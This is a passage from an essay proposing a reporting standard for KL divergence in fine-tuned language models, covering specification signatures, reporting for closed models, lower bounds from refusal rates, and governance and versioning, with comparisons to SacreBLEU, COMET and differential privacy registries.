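An author would follow a result such as "12.0 ± 0.5 nats per response (coverage factor 2), mean length 240 tokens" with a specification string in three parts, separated by slashes. The first part defines the quantity by listing the direction of the divergence, unit, averaging rule, reference model, prompts, chat template, temperature, truncation and length limit. The second lists the estimator, sample size, number format and software version used to estimate it. The third gives the version of the standard.

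If two signatures match up to the first slash and use the same version, the figures measure distance from the same reference on the same prompts, so a reader can compare them within their uncertainties. If only the unit differs, the reader can convert one figure to the other's unit. If the code after "ref" or "p" differs, no arithmetic will make the figures comparable. A program could run this check on hundreds of papers.

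The measuring software should print the signature from the settings it actually used, since Marie and colleagues found that authors often leave signatures out. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) takes this approach for another translation metric. Its code produces the score and diagnostics in one pass, so a researcher can follow its protocol with one command.

Easy comparison also gives developers a reason to tune to the reported figure. A developer could add a KL penalty on the public test prompts alone, which could lower the reported figure to 2 nats while the policy stays at 12 on other prompts. Another could train five times and report the run with the lowest KL. The maintainers could make the first practice harder by keeping some prompts secret and replacing the public ones from time to time. To discourage the second, the report could state how many runs there were and how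 the developer chose among them. The standard should not set a target, because a low KL is not an achievement in itself, and even a policy that has learned nothing has a KL of zero.

### Confidential models and hidden probabilities

A company can complete the minimum report without releasing any weights. The checksum would let an auditor confirm later that the company had supplied the same file, though it does not prove that the figure is right. The company can also run its code on a public reference pair and report that result beside its own. The NeurIPS guidelines similarly allow limited access to closed models but say that other researchers should have some path to reproducing or verifying the results.

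A company that will not release its model's responses could publish one row of numbers per response, with the prompt number, length, log-ratio and full-vocabulary total. Readers could then recalculate the averages and the sampling error, though they could not check the scoring.

If a company withholds an item, the form should say "withheld", because a blank could also mean that nobody measured it. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), the NIST draft on the privacy registry, sorts entries into three tiers by how much detail is public, and stresses that the tier is not a rating of quality. Public lists can add some pressure to disclose. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, puts organizations that do not publish their parameters in a separate group at the end.

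Outside researchers face a harder problem when they can use a model only through an interface that hides its probabilities. To calculate K1, they need the probability that the reference model assigns to text written by the policy. They cannot get this from an interface that returns only text, or from one that gives probabilities only for text the model itself generates. The developer must also still offer the reference model.

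Text alone can still give a lower limit, because sorting responses into categories never increases the KL divergence. Suppose the reference refuses 10 percent of a set of prompts and the policy refuses 40 percent. The divergence between those two rates is

0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) = 0.31 nats

so the average KL per response is at least 0.31 nats, apart from sampling error in the two rates. The true value could be 12. A report based on this method should give the result as "at least 0.31 nats" and never in the field for a measured KL.

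### Upkeep and new versions

SacreBLEU began as one researcher's open-source program, and a KL standard could start the same way. The maintainers of training libraries could then add the signature to their software, and conferences could add a line to their checklists. Marie and colleagues argue that a guideline is useful only if authors adopt it and reviewers check that they have.

A standard with many users would need a group to settle disputes. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, or a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC could host it. Altman and colleagues propose a detailed model for such a group, with a steering committee and an editorial board of three to nine members each, two-year terms, published votes and a permanent log of changes. Their quorum rule needs fixing before anyone copies it, because the editorial board can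 decide nothing unless at least six members take part, yet the draft permits a board of three.

Under the same draft, NIST could change or remove any entry. This dependence on one government agency is a risk. On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use only confidentiality techniques dating from the early 1970s. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a protest also signed by other leading researchers, says the order abandons half a century of progress. The order does not cover the registry, but it is a reason to keep copies of any standard, its prompts and its reference pairs in several independent archives.

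The most serious objection is that a standard could commit the field to a poor measure too early. Marie and colleagues found that 98.8 percent of the machine translation papers they surveyed used BLEU, although researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics in the previous decade that they claimed were better. About 89 percent of those metrics never appeared in another translation paper at the main conferences. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU partly to keep their results comparable with earlier work, so the comparability that a standard promises can also keep a weak measure in use.

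Differential privacy has had a similar problem. Researchers usually report ε at one chosen δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who tries to detect whether a record was in the training data and accepts a 10 percent false alarm rate. In its example, a full analysis shows that the attacker could detect at most 61 percent of the training records, but a reader who knew only ε and δ could put the limit no lower than 99.95 percent.

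Under one proposal, a good reporting measure should consist of one or two numbers, allow comparison by its budget number, and represent the guarantee accurately. Reverse KL meets the first criterion, but it meets the second only for policies with the same reference and prompts. It does poorly on the third if readers take it as a measure of optimization, since policies with equal KL can have very different gains in reward. A KL standard should therefore fix how authors describe and store their measurements, and leave the choice of headline figure open to revision. If authors store the log-probabilities, later researchers could calculate many new measures for old models without running them again.

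Version numbers would keep such revisions from causing confusion. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that between an old and a newer installation of the COMET translation metric, one system's English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while its English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. No single correction could reconcile the two installations, and some papers do not make clear which version they used.

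The first part of the version number should change whenever the same models and responses could give a different KL value, for example if the default began to exclude responses that hit the length limit. Adding an optional field would change only the second part. Before each major release, the maintainers should measure the reference pairs under the old and new rules and publish both sets of values. The software should keep the old rules available so an author can report a new model under version 1 when comparing it with an older model.
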